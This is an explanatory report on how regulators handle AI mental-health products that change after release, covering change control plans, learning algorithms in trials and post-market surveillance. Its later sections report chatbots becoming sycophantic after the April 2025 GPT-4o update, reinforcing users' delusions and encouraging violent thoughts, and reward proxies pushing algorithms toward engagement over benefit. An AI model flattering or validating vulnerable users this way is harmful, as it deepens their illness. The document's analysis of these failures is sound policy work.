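It is unclear whether any psychiatric or behavioural product has a predetermined change control plan. Rejoyn, the depression app, has none on record. The four neurology plans could include one for such a product, because FDA regulations classify computerised behavioural therapy devices as neurological devices, but the counts do not show whether they do.

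Public information about the plans is also uneven. Of the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found, 90% had a public list of modifications, but only 72% disclosed all four elements the researchers looked for: the list, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the maker would notify users. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 33% used a message in the software. Someone using a chatbot alone at home could easily miss revised instructions.

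### Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union

In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's MHRA published five joint principles for predetermined change control plans. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed for the product's whole life. In its guidance, the FDA turns most of these principles into specific requests, such as for pass marks and public summaries. The principles aren't legally binding, so a plan that satisfies them still needs a basis in each country's law. *Responsibility and Regulation* (2024) describes the MHRA as proposing to add these plans to British device rules. In October 2026 American and British officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

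The EU's AI Act has a similar effect. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, whenever a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented do not count as substantial under Article 43(4).

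*Responsibility and Regulation* describes a possible contradiction between the two articles, because one appears to exempt systems that keep learning while the other covers any change that affects compliance. The contradiction largely disappears because the Act exempts only changes that the provider settled beforehand, much as an American plan does.

The larger difficulty is that medical devices in the EU must also satisfy the Medical Device Regulation, which does not yet provide for change plans. An update that the AI Act permits may still count as a significant change under device law and require a new assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost and paperwork often lead makers to sell their devices with a static model. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform that would add change plans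 to device law, but legislators have not adopted it.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices do not apply yet either. Regulation 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, delayed them by a year, to August 2028. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify where existing device rules give equivalent protection and the AI Act's requirements can be relaxed. The depression chatbot would probably be high-risk, since that category covers medical AI that needs an independent conformity assessment.

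### Specifying acceptable change in advance

Change plans have so far mostly let makers replace one locked version of a system with another, though supporters sometimes present them as the answer to systems that learn. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a 2025 article, argues that traditional validation is inadequate for AI because it assumes the system never changes, and that plans can exploit the benefits of continuous learning. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that an authorised plan is no "blanket permission" for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

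Every plan assumes that the maker can describe an acceptable change before making it and can detect whether anything else changed. This is reasonable for software that checks images for a misplaced feeding tube, because its output is a simple judgement and a large enough test will probably reveal whether retraining has made that judgement worse for some group of patients.

Many properties of a chatbot's replies affect patients, and its maker will have written specifications for only a few. The FDA expects the maker to check that a change leaves the device's other specifications intact, but this check does not cover properties that nobody specified, such as tone, how often the chatbot disagrees, when it suggests calling a friend, and how it ends a late-night conversation.

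To a large extent, this is a weakness of testing in general, which a new submission would not cure. An FDA reviewer who received every update would mostly see the same scores that the maker sees under a plan, only months later. But a reviewer who sees the results can still notice something odd and ask for transcripts or another study, whereas under a plan the maker can release an update before anyone outside the company has looked at it. How much this matters depends on how often reviewers would catch problems that the tests had missed, and nobody has experience of this with therapy chatbots.

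Lenz also points out that under the FDA's quality rules, a design change triggers new verification after release, but a generative product's performance can drift without any such change. Lenz thinks change plans could help and that the quality rules may need updating too. A plan could require the maker to repeat its tests at fixed intervals, even if it has released nothing new. That would detect a change in the chatbot's behaviour, but not a change in the people who use it, unless the maker also updated the test cases.

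Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome predetermined change control plans but conclude that they do not allow for open-ended adaptation. Makers often cannot predict which changes will be useful when they apply to the regulator, and American experience suggests that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

The most workable plan for the depression chatbot would probably cover only some parts of the product. One is a separate program that reads each message and flags a possible crisis. Its output is narrow, and the maker can test it much as Fibresolve's developers tested theirs. The same applies to support for a new phone or an updated list of emergency numbers. The language model that conducts the therapy would stay fixed unless the maker filed a new submission with clinical evidence.

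Keeping the model fixed could leave patients with an older system for a year while better ones exist, including some that might handle a crisis more safely. A maker could argue for a wider plan if its trials of several versions showed that those with similar test scores also produced similar recovery. The FDA would then have grounds to trust the tests for the next version, at least if that version was built in much the same way.

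## Learning from users and updates to the underlying model

A predetermined change control plan covers updates that a maker decides to release. The product patients use can also change without such a decision, if the software learns from its users or the supplier of its foundation model alters that model.

### Policies and update rules

Software that learns from its users has a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on the user's current state. The state is the information the system has at that moment, such as the time of day and the user's recent mood scores. An action might be sending a message or sending nothing. Unlike a locked product, which has only a policy, the software also has an update rule that determines how new data change the policy.

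These ideas come from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a set of probabilities for the possible actions, given the current state and everything that has happened so far. Two users in the same state may therefore get different treatment by chance.

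The simplest learning algorithms are called bandits, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A bandit algorithm looks only at the reward that follows each action and ignores any effect on later decisions. Suppose an app for people with low mood has two messages, A and B, and sends one of them each day. The reward is 1 if the user opens the message and 0 if not. A popular method called Thompson sampling would work like this:

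1. The algorithm starts with a wide range of plausible opening rates for each message.
2. Each day it draws one rate at random from each range and sends the message with the higher draw.
3. It records whether the user opened the message.
4. It shifts and narrows the range for that message to fit the new result, then returns to step 2.

Step 2 is the policy and step 4 is the update rule. If users have opened A 12 times out of 20 and B 8 times out of 20, the algorithm sends A about nine days in ten. It still sends B occasionally, because 20 attempts each are too few to rule out that B is better. A contextual bandit also uses the user's state, so it could learn to send A in the morning and B at night.

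### Choosing the wrong reward

Suppose that, in the long run, users open A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Reading A lifts their mood by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, and reading B lifts it by 0.3. In this invented example, a learning algorithm that correctly maximizes opens can make the treatment worse by favoring A.

| Policy | Opened, per 100 messages | Total lift in mood, per 100 messages |
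|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60 | 6 points |
| A 80% of the time, B 20% | 56 | 7.2 points |
| A coin toss each day | 50 | 9 points |
| Always B | 40 | 12 points |

An algorithm that maximises opens starts by choosing between A and B almost at random, then settles on A, which gives users half the benefit of B. Users therefore get less from the app as the algorithm learns.

The maker could reward improvements in mood instead, but the app would then learn much more slowly. If users' mood scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the app would need to send each message about 17,400 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in mood, but only about 95 times to detect the difference in opens. Developers therefore have a strong practical reason to reward users' immediate responses.

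Researchers running real trials have faced the same choice. MiWaves is an app that aims to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the app's algorithm was rewarded for how much participants engaged with the app and its messages. Engagement may well be necessary for the app to help, but a participant could read every message and still use as much cannabis as before.

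### HeartSteps and the micro-randomised trial

HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive adults to walk, began without a learning algorithm. In the first trial, described in *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), 37 adults used the app for 42 days. Five times a day, it sent an activity suggestion with a fixed probability of 0.30.

This is a micro-randomised trial. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) explains that this design randomises decisions about an intervention repeatedly over time. HeartSteps could make up to 7,770 random decisions, whereas an ordinary trial would have randomised each of the 37 people once. By comparing what people did after a suggestion with what they did after none, researchers can estimate whether suggestions help, in which circumstances, and whether the effect wears off.

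Such a trial measures immediate effects well. For a depression chatbot, it could show that a breathing exercise calms patients within the hour, but not that the chatbot helps them recover over three months. Showing that would still require an ordinary trial, in which some patients never receive the chatbot.

The second version of HeartSteps, for people with mildly raised blood pressure, replaced the fixed probability with a contextual bandit. The algorithm analysed each participant's responses to earlier suggestions every night, according to *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*. If someone walked more after suggestions in the morning, the probability of a morning suggestion rose. If they stopped responding, the probability fell to give them a break.

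The team chose this algorithm by testing candidates on simulated participants modelled on data from the first trial. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how poorly those data matched the new trial. The first participants lived in Michigan and wore a Jawbone tracker, while the new ones lived in Seattle and wore a Fitbit. The new algorithm also used a measure of how much people opened the app, which the first trial had not recorded. Simulation can rule out a bad update rule with little effort, but it depends on assumptions about users whom nobody has observed yet.

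The reward has also changed. The second version maximised steps in the 30 minutes after a suggestion. Gazi and colleagues plan to use people's feelings about physical activity as the reward in the third, because recent evidence suggests that these feelings matter more for keeping up a habit than short bursts of walking do. The researchers made this change between trials. The algorithm could not have made it, because an update rule improves the policy for a given reward but does not change the reward.

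### Oralytics

Oralytics prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, and its developers have published an unusually complete record of how it learned. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 79 people used it for 70 days each between September 2023 and July 2024. An electric toothbrush measured their brushing. Twice a day, an hour before each participant's usual brushing time, a contextual bandit decided whether to send a prompt.

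The algorithm used the time of day, the participant's brushing and the number of prompts over the past week, and whether they had opened the app the day before. From these it estimated how likely a prompt was to help more than no prompt, converted the estimate into a probability of sending one, and used that probability to decide at random whether to send it. Every Sunday it updated its estimates with the data collected so far from all participants.

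The reward was the quality of brushing minus a penalty for prompting. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that the penalty applied when someone had already received many prompts, particularly if they were brushing well. It represented the harm an extra prompt might do later, such as teaching people to ignore the app. A therapy chatbot could use a similar penalty to discourage excessive use, though its maker would have to decide how much use is excessive.

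All participants shared one policy, because 140 decisions per person were too few for the algorithm to learn much about anyone individually. As a result, each person's treatment depended partly on how others had responded. In simulations based on the trial data, good brushing averaged 69.7 seconds under the shared policy and 69.4 under separate policies. The developers conclude that sharing was worthwhile, but a difference of 0.3 seconds is too small to affect dental health.

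To find out whether the algorithm had really learned anything, the developers picked 16 combinations of circumstances. For each, they simulated the trial 500 times, assuming prompts had no effect in those circumstances, and compared the results with the real trial. The algorithm had apparently learned that prompts help in the evening when someone has been brushing poorly and has received few prompts. It had also apparently learned that they do not help in the morning when someone is brushing well, has received several prompts and used the app the day before.

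In a third case, the algorithm also appeared to have learned that prompts work, this time for someone who brushed poorly in the morning, had received several prompts and had not opened the app. But the simulations produced very similar patterns when prompts had no effect, so this was probably chance. Someone watching the estimates rise week by week during the trial could not have told whether the effect was real. With 16 combinations, one of the other apparent successes could also be due to chance.

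### Whether learning improves on random messages

Evidence that an algorithm has learned something is weaker than evidence that users are better off. The largest test so far is PEARL, a trial by Google and academic researchers among Fitbit users. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,463 people to four groups. One group received no messages, and the other three received one message a day from the same library. The app chose messages at random for one of these three groups, used answers to an initial survey for another, and used a contextual bandit for the third.

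Comparing the bandit with random choice isolates the benefit of learning, because both groups could get the same messages. In the first month, the bandit group increased its walking by 218 steps a day more than the random group. In the second month, which the researchers used for their main analysis, the difference was 147 steps and no longer statistically significant (adjusted p=0.19). None of the four comparisons planned for the main analysis reached significance. The bandit group outperformed the group without messages by 210 steps a day, but this is less than 4% of the pre-study average of about 5,600.

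The analysis also included only 57% of the people enrolled, and the researchers registered the trial retrospectively. Their description of the algorithm contradicts itself about how often it chose a message at random instead of using its own recommendation, so it is unclear whether about a quarter of the messages were random or three quarters. A regulator would need to know this share because it determines how many of the messages users received were chosen by the learned policy.

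PEARL did have a useful safeguard. The algorithm recalculated its policy every week, and the team tested each new policy on held-out data before using it. A learning product can therefore be tested before every update, much as it would be under a change control plan. For a depression chatbot, this safeguard seems worth a week's delay.

### What exactly is being validated

A trial of a learning system could support three different claims: that one policy works, that the update rule tends to produce good policies, or that no policy the system is allowed to reach would be dangerous.

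In the most familiar approach, the maker validates a policy by freezing it and running an ordinary trial, but the results become outdated with the next update. Trella and colleagues argue that an algorithm that learns during a trial can be validated only after the trial ends, when participants have already received the interventions it chose.

Validating the update rule requires repeated tests, first in simulations and then in trials like PEARL that compare learned choices with random ones. A successful test shows that the rule produced good policies from those users' data. The rule may produce worse policies if the app later attracts sicker patients, or if a phone update breaks the sensor that supplies the reward.

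The limits are easiest to validate when the system has few possible actions. Suppose the depression chatbot keeps its language model fixed and learns only which of six approved exercises to offer each evening, based on which of 16 states the patient is in. There are 6^16, or about 2.8 trillion, policies that always make the same choice in the same state, which is too many to test. But if clinicians check all 96 combinations of exercise and state and find each one acceptable, no policy can choose an unacceptable exercise.

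This does not cover repetition. An exercise that is harmless once may do harm if a patient gets it thirty nights in a row, so the limits would have to cap how often the chatbot can repeat an exercise. Staying within the limits also shows only that the system is tolerably safe. A chatbot could do so while always offering the least helpful exercise, so the maker would still need evidence that the update rule benefits patients.

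Oralytics had limits of this kind. It could only send a prompt from a prepared collection or send nothing. Its developers kept the probability of a prompt away from both 0 and 1, which prevented the algorithm from settling on one choice too early and left enough random variation for researchers to measure the effect of prompts afterwards. In the invented example, an app that had to send B at least 20% of the time would keep collecting the mood data that could reveal its mistake.

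If the learning changes the language model itself, for instance by training it on conversations with patients, the maker has no list of actions to check, because every reply may change a little. The maker would need evidence for the update rule alone, and no published trial provides this for a therapy chatbot. As with planned updates, current methods work best if the conversational model stays fixed and only a small, separate component learns.

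### Monitoring an algorithm as it learns

Trella and colleagues published guidelines in May 2026 for monitoring such algorithms, based on Oralytics and MiWaves. They sort problems by severity:

| Severity | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Something harms participants' experience or ruins the data | The algorithm sends far too many messages |
| Yellow | The algorithm cannot learn or choose actions properly | Data about a participant's state do not arrive |
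| Green | Staff need to document an event for later analysis | The algorithm crashed and someone restarted it |

Each system also needs fallback methods that take over automatically when something fails. Every morning, Oralytics prepared a schedule of prompts for the rest of a participant's time in the trial. The phone could follow this schedule if it lost contact with the server. The service went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 people, and again in January 2024, affecting 24. Their phones kept following the last schedule they had received. If the algorithm could not produce a schedule, the system chose each prompt with probability 0.5.

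On the first day of the MiWaves trial, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm's list of participants did not change, so one person received the option meant for another. The developers fixed the error within a day. Such a mix-up hardly matters in an app that picks between two harmless options, but a therapy chatbot that confused two patients' histories could do serious harm.

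These safeguards protect against technical faults, such as malformed data. The guidelines explicitly exclude problems like a bad starting point or a change in the population from their definition of learning failures. An algorithm that correctly learned to send message A because users open it would trigger no alert at any level, even if the message did not help them. To catch that, a maker has to track an outcome that the algorithm is not designed to maximise, such as a monthly depression score, and compare it with the same outcome in patients on a fixed policy. Trella and colleagues also expect that language models, whose outputs vary, will require additions to their framework.

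### A brain implant that adjusts itself

In February 2025, the FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive version of deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that sends electrical pulses through implanted electrodes. The usual version stimulates continuously at a level the clinician sets. The adaptive version changes the stimulation from moment to moment in response to the patient's brain activity. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) lists it as supplement 478 to an application that the agency first approved in 1997.

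The electrodes measure brain signals that tend to rise when the effect of medication wears off. According to Medtronic, the device increases stimulation when the signal rises above a range the clinician has set, and reduces it when the signal falls below that range. The clinician also sets upper and lower limits for stimulation. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* explains that in one of the device's two modes, the clinician can set how long the signal must stay outside the range before the device reacts, from 1.2 to 2 seconds.

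This device has a policy but no update rule. The stimulation changes throughout the day, but the rule that connects signal to stimulation stays as the clinician set it, so the FDA could evaluate the rule and its limits once. The device is a good precedent for adjusting treatment within limits that a clinician sets for each patient, but a weak one for software that rewrites its own rule.

The main trial, ADAPT-PD, also showed that the limits need skilled attention. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* reports that the researchers excluded about a third of the 68 people enrolled from the analysis because these patients could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or had too poor a signal. Only 30 tolerated both adaptive modes. Adaptive stimulation did better than continuous stimulation in roughly 45% to 65% of patients, depending on the mode. This comparison was unblinded, according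 to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, so expectations may have influenced it. Still, 43 of the 68 chose to stay on the adaptive setting.

In a smaller study of eight patients, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, clinicians had trouble choosing the right signal and thresholds, and some devices adapted to electrical interference instead of to the disease. The limits on stimulation restrict the harm such an error can do. A prescriber could likewise restrict which exercises the depression chatbot offers and how long its sessions last. But a chatbot has no signal as direct as the electrodes' signal, and it is much harder to set a maximum for agreeableness than for stimulation.

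### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A supplier's update can change a product that has no learning algorithm of its own. The best-documented example of an update going badly involved GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model markedly more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

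OpenAI explained the failure in a May 2 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so their ratings probably pushed the model further toward agreement. Like an opened message in the earlier example, a thumbs-up is quick to collect but only loosely related to whether the user is better off.

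The update had passed OpenAI's tests. It generally scored well on standard evaluations, and the small number of users who compared it with the old version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with deliberate misuse, although the company also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

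On the evening of April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the model's sycophancy. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to complete. It then promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that its safety work had to take this into account.

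These are sensible changes, and the company was unusually open about its mistake. But they are voluntary, and the supplier's main product is a general assistant. Some testers had noticed the problem, so a rule that let their concerns delay a launch might have prevented the mistake. For a medical product, such a rule may be more useful than one more automated test.

### If a therapy product had used the model

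Suppose the depression chatbot had run on GPT-4o and always used the version then live in ChatGPT. Its replies would have changed three times in a week without its maker releasing anything. A patient who wrote on Thursday that their family would be better off without them might have received a careful question about the thought. On Saturday, the new version might have agreed that the family was treating them terribly and praised them for seeing it. By Monday, the emergency instructions would have changed the replies again, and by Wednesday the patient would have had the old version back.

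A test for missed crises might not have caught the change, and the quality rules would not have required new verification unless the maker had changed the design. According to Covington, the FDA's view is that the device maker must evaluate the finished device, no matter who supplied the model inside it. The maker would therefore have been responsible for a change it did not make or know about.

A maker can avoid most unexpected changes by using a fixed, dated version of the model, if the supplier offers one. This only postpones the problem, because suppliers eventually retire old versions. If a supplier gives six months' notice and a new clinical trial takes a year, the maker has to switch without trial results or withdraw the product, leaving patients without their treatment. Even with a fixed version, some of the product's behavior may still change. Hall Render notes that third-party models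 can also affect what a product refuses to discuss, its content policies and the format of its output. A new filter that blocked all talk of self-harm could stop the chatbot from helping a patient who brings it up.

The maker could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, so that the model changes only when the maker changes it. The maker would then have to maintain and secure the model, and would no longer receive the supplier's safety improvements automatically. For a treatment that people use alone at home, this control seems worth the extra work, provided the model is good enough.

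In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how makers should detect and evaluate changes to a third-party model. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible mechanisms. A contract could require notice, a period of overlap between versions and a right to return to the old one. A maker could also send the model the same few hundred test messages every day and look for unexpected differences in its replies, although this would have caught the April update only if the tests had measured flattery. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering a range of ways to handle changes, from documentation in the maker's own quality system to authorisation by the agency before the change takes effect. Prior authorisation is possible only if the supplier is willing to delay the change until the agency has decided.

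### Foundation model master files

Device makers and the FDA may know little about how a supplier's model works, because much of that information is a trade secret. The agency has suggested adapting the existing device master file arrangement. A model developer could voluntarily send confidential information directly to the FDA, and a device maker could refer to it in its own application with the developer's permission. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this with drug capsules. A capsule manufacturer may not want to tell the drug company what the capsules are made of, but the FDA needs to know.

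A file could describe the model's training methods, known limitations, safety measures and results on health-related tests, according to HLTH (2026). Innolitics also lists the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and commitments about updates. One file could support many products built on the same model, so the FDA would not have to ask each product's maker for information the maker doesn't have.

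The idea has limits. Filing would be voluntary, and a supplier that earns little from medical products may see no reason to take part. A file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. Because the information is confidential, a maker could cite a file without being able to read it. The FDA might then learn of a weakness that the maker needs to test for but does not know about. The FDA says its discussion paper does not address whether its existing legal powers would be sufficient.

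A master file also contains only what the supplier knows. If OpenAI had filed its results before the April 2025 update, the FDA would have received good scores and no measurement of sycophancy. A commitment to give notice of updates would have been more useful, because a therapy company could have tried the new version on its own test conversations before patients used it. Unlike a capsule recipe, a model changes every few months, so a file's value would depend largely on whether the developer agrees to keep it current and to warn device makers before a change.

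## Detecting harm in ordinary use

Even a supplier that announces every change to its model can't tell a therapy company how patients will fare with the new version over the following months. Post-market surveillance is meant to show that.

### Reports, follow-up studies and recalls

American surveillance consists mostly of incident reports and studies that makers run after authorisation, according to *Postmarket Surveillance of Software Medical Devices*. A maker must report any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it recurred. It normally has 30 days to report, or five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

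The reporting period starts when an employee learns something that reasonably suggests a reportable event. If a patient has described a suicide attempt to the depression chatbot in detail but nobody at the company has read the conversation, the period has probably not started.

The FDA can also order a follow-up study of a Class II or III device, for instance if a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. The depression chatbot would probably meet that test because it could miss a suicidal crisis. In a recall, the maker corrects a product or takes it off the market. For software, the correction is usually an update.

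Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, makers must actively collect clinical data for as long as a device is in use and revise their clinical evaluation accordingly. They must also report a significant rise in minor incidents. This reporting duty suits therapy chatbots well, since their harms may be individually small and show up only as a pattern. But the regulation does not specify how to conduct studies with AI devices, as *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* points out.

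### Malfunction, drift and harm by design

The addiction app reSET was designed to let patients spin a wheel for rewards after a clean drug test. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall reSET Mobile App* (2021) records that from August 10, 2020 to April 30, 2021, a software fault let them spin regardless of the test result. The maker, Pear Therapeutics, fixed the app and three weeks later began notifying customers, who had 812 units in total. It encouraged clinicians to review patients with positive tests, because the treatment might have been less effective. Comparing the test results with the spins could have revealed the fault, yet it lasted more than eight months.

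Software can also get worse even when its code hasn't changed. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways this happens. In covariate shift, the mix of users changes, as when a chatbot tested on moderately depressed people starts to attract severely ill ones. In concept drift, the same input comes to mean something different. If teenagers adopt a new slang word for suicide, a crisis detector that worked last year may miss it.

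Finally, a chatbot can do harm while working as its maker intended. A lonely patient might gradually stop calling friends because the chatbot is warm, unhurried and available at three in the morning, even though the code has no fault and the chatbot's performance has not changed.

Under the American reporting system, a serious injury is reportable even if the device did what it should, and the rules include inadequate design as a possible cause. Babic and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they argue that the system does not track problems without a malfunction. But a patient's lost friendships or slower recovery are not reportable, and even a suicide attempt goes unreported unless somebody connects it with the software.

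Their other argument, that some faults are visible only across a group of patients, is harder to answer. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can tell from that case whether the device was wrong. The same is true when one depressed patient relapses. A relapse rate of 40% where doctors expected 30% would suggest a fault, but individual reports can't show that rate.

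### What the incident database contains

Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device incidents. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports. They are not necessarily the worst devices, because their makers may have reported more diligently. MAUDE also does not record how many people use a product, so nobody can convert the counts into rates.

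The reports often lacked basic information. None included the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports for devices in general. Two reports were classified as deaths, but neither narrative gave any reason to think the device was involved.

Recalls are a second source of evidence, and two studies have compared them with earlier clinical testing. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. After adjustment for factors such as company type and medical specialty, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

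*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, largely the same ones. The raw recall rates follow the same pattern, at 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. But for a typical imaging device with no reported safety problems, the modeled one-year risk of recall was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around both figures was several times larger than the gap between them. Clinical testing may well catch faults early, but careful companies may also both test more and make fewer mistakes.

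More worrying for surveillance, one of Ren and colleagues' tables shows that 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching incident report in MAUDE and no safety notice in the European data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* likewise found that slightly more AI devices had a recall (5.8%) than a reported adverse event (5.2%). Makers evidently find many faults by other means, such as their own testing. Those means can detect a reward wheel that spins when it shouldn't, but may not detect that a chatbot has become too comforting.

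Digital therapeutics have almost no record of incidents to study. FDA's *TPLC*, a database that gathers the history of each type of device, lists two incident reports for substance-use therapy apps, one from 2022 and one from 2025. The problems include an irregular heartbeat and low blood sodium, and both reports carry the code for an adverse event with no identified fault in the device or its use. For insomnia therapy apps, the database lists one report, from 2023, with symptoms including a seizure, anxiety and neck pain. These counts may omit earlier reports, since the database lets users choose the starting year.

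Three reports could mean that the apps are very safe or that harms go unreported. A low rate of harm would not be surprising, because the apps teach fixed lessons to patients who are also under a clinician's care. But the studies of EndeavorRx recorded side effects such as frustration and headaches because researchers asked about them. Nobody asks patients who use the apps at home, and a patient whose insomnia gets worse will probably just stop using the app.

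### Why harm to the mind is hard to see

A chatbot conversation that deepens a patient's despair may look like any other, whereas an infusion pump that delivers a double dose leaves evidence. People with major depression also often get worse without using any software, and suicidal thoughts are a symptom of the illness. If a patient has them in the second month of treatment, the chatbot may have contributed, failed to help, or had nothing to do with it.

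The harm can also build up slowly and out of a doctor's sight. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who was receiving medication for a first episode of psychosis. After six weeks he had barely improved, and his parents reported that he was growing secretive. He was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. A doctor who didn't know about the chatbot might have concluded that the drug was failing and changed the prescription.

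Patients may admit to using a chatbot but not disclose what they tell it, according to the review *The Parallel Consultation*. A person who has come to believe that the chatbot has revealed a conspiracy is unlikely to report that belief as a side effect, because a delusion feels true to the person who has it.

Even a well-documented case usually has other explanations. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on excerpts from a patient's conversations in which the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. He had also been taking drugs that can cause mania. The excerpts are good evidence of what the chatbot did, but they can't show how ill he would have become without it.

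### Worsening symptoms and reinforced delusions

PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that Danish researchers searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT", and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worsening delusions, in 11 cases.

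Dividing 38 by either 126 or 54,000 does not give a rate of harm. The 126 are only the patients whose clinicians wrote about a chatbot, and using 54,000 means assuming that everyone else was unharmed. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that such notes became more frequent over time, but clinicians have also heard more about the problem and may ask about it more often. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, considers chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia. This seems right as a precaution, although the notes don't prove that chatbots harm these patients.

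The study also shows how evidence changes as it passes through incident trackers outside device law. The preprint *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* looked for notes "compatible with" harm. The AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) presented this as a finding that chatbots can worsen delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts.

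In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of users' messages, and signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in about a third of cases.

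These percentages come from conversations that had already gone badly. Many participants came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions. Without logs from people who used chatbots as heavily and stayed well, nobody can say how unusual that level of flattery is.

The logs are still useful for testing. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests how newer chatbots continue real conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals. Current models still show behaviours linked to these spirals. Because the histories contain what users wrote over many turns, the test is harder than one in which a scripted patient announces a delusion in the first message. It can't show how the user would have responded to a better reply.

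### OpenAI's figures on crises and dependence

In early October 2025, Psychiatric Times (2025) published a review whose authors knew of no systematic monitoring of chatbot harms. Later that month, OpenAI released estimates for ChatGPT in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The third column of the table uses Platformer's figure of more than 800 million weekly users.

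| Possible sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

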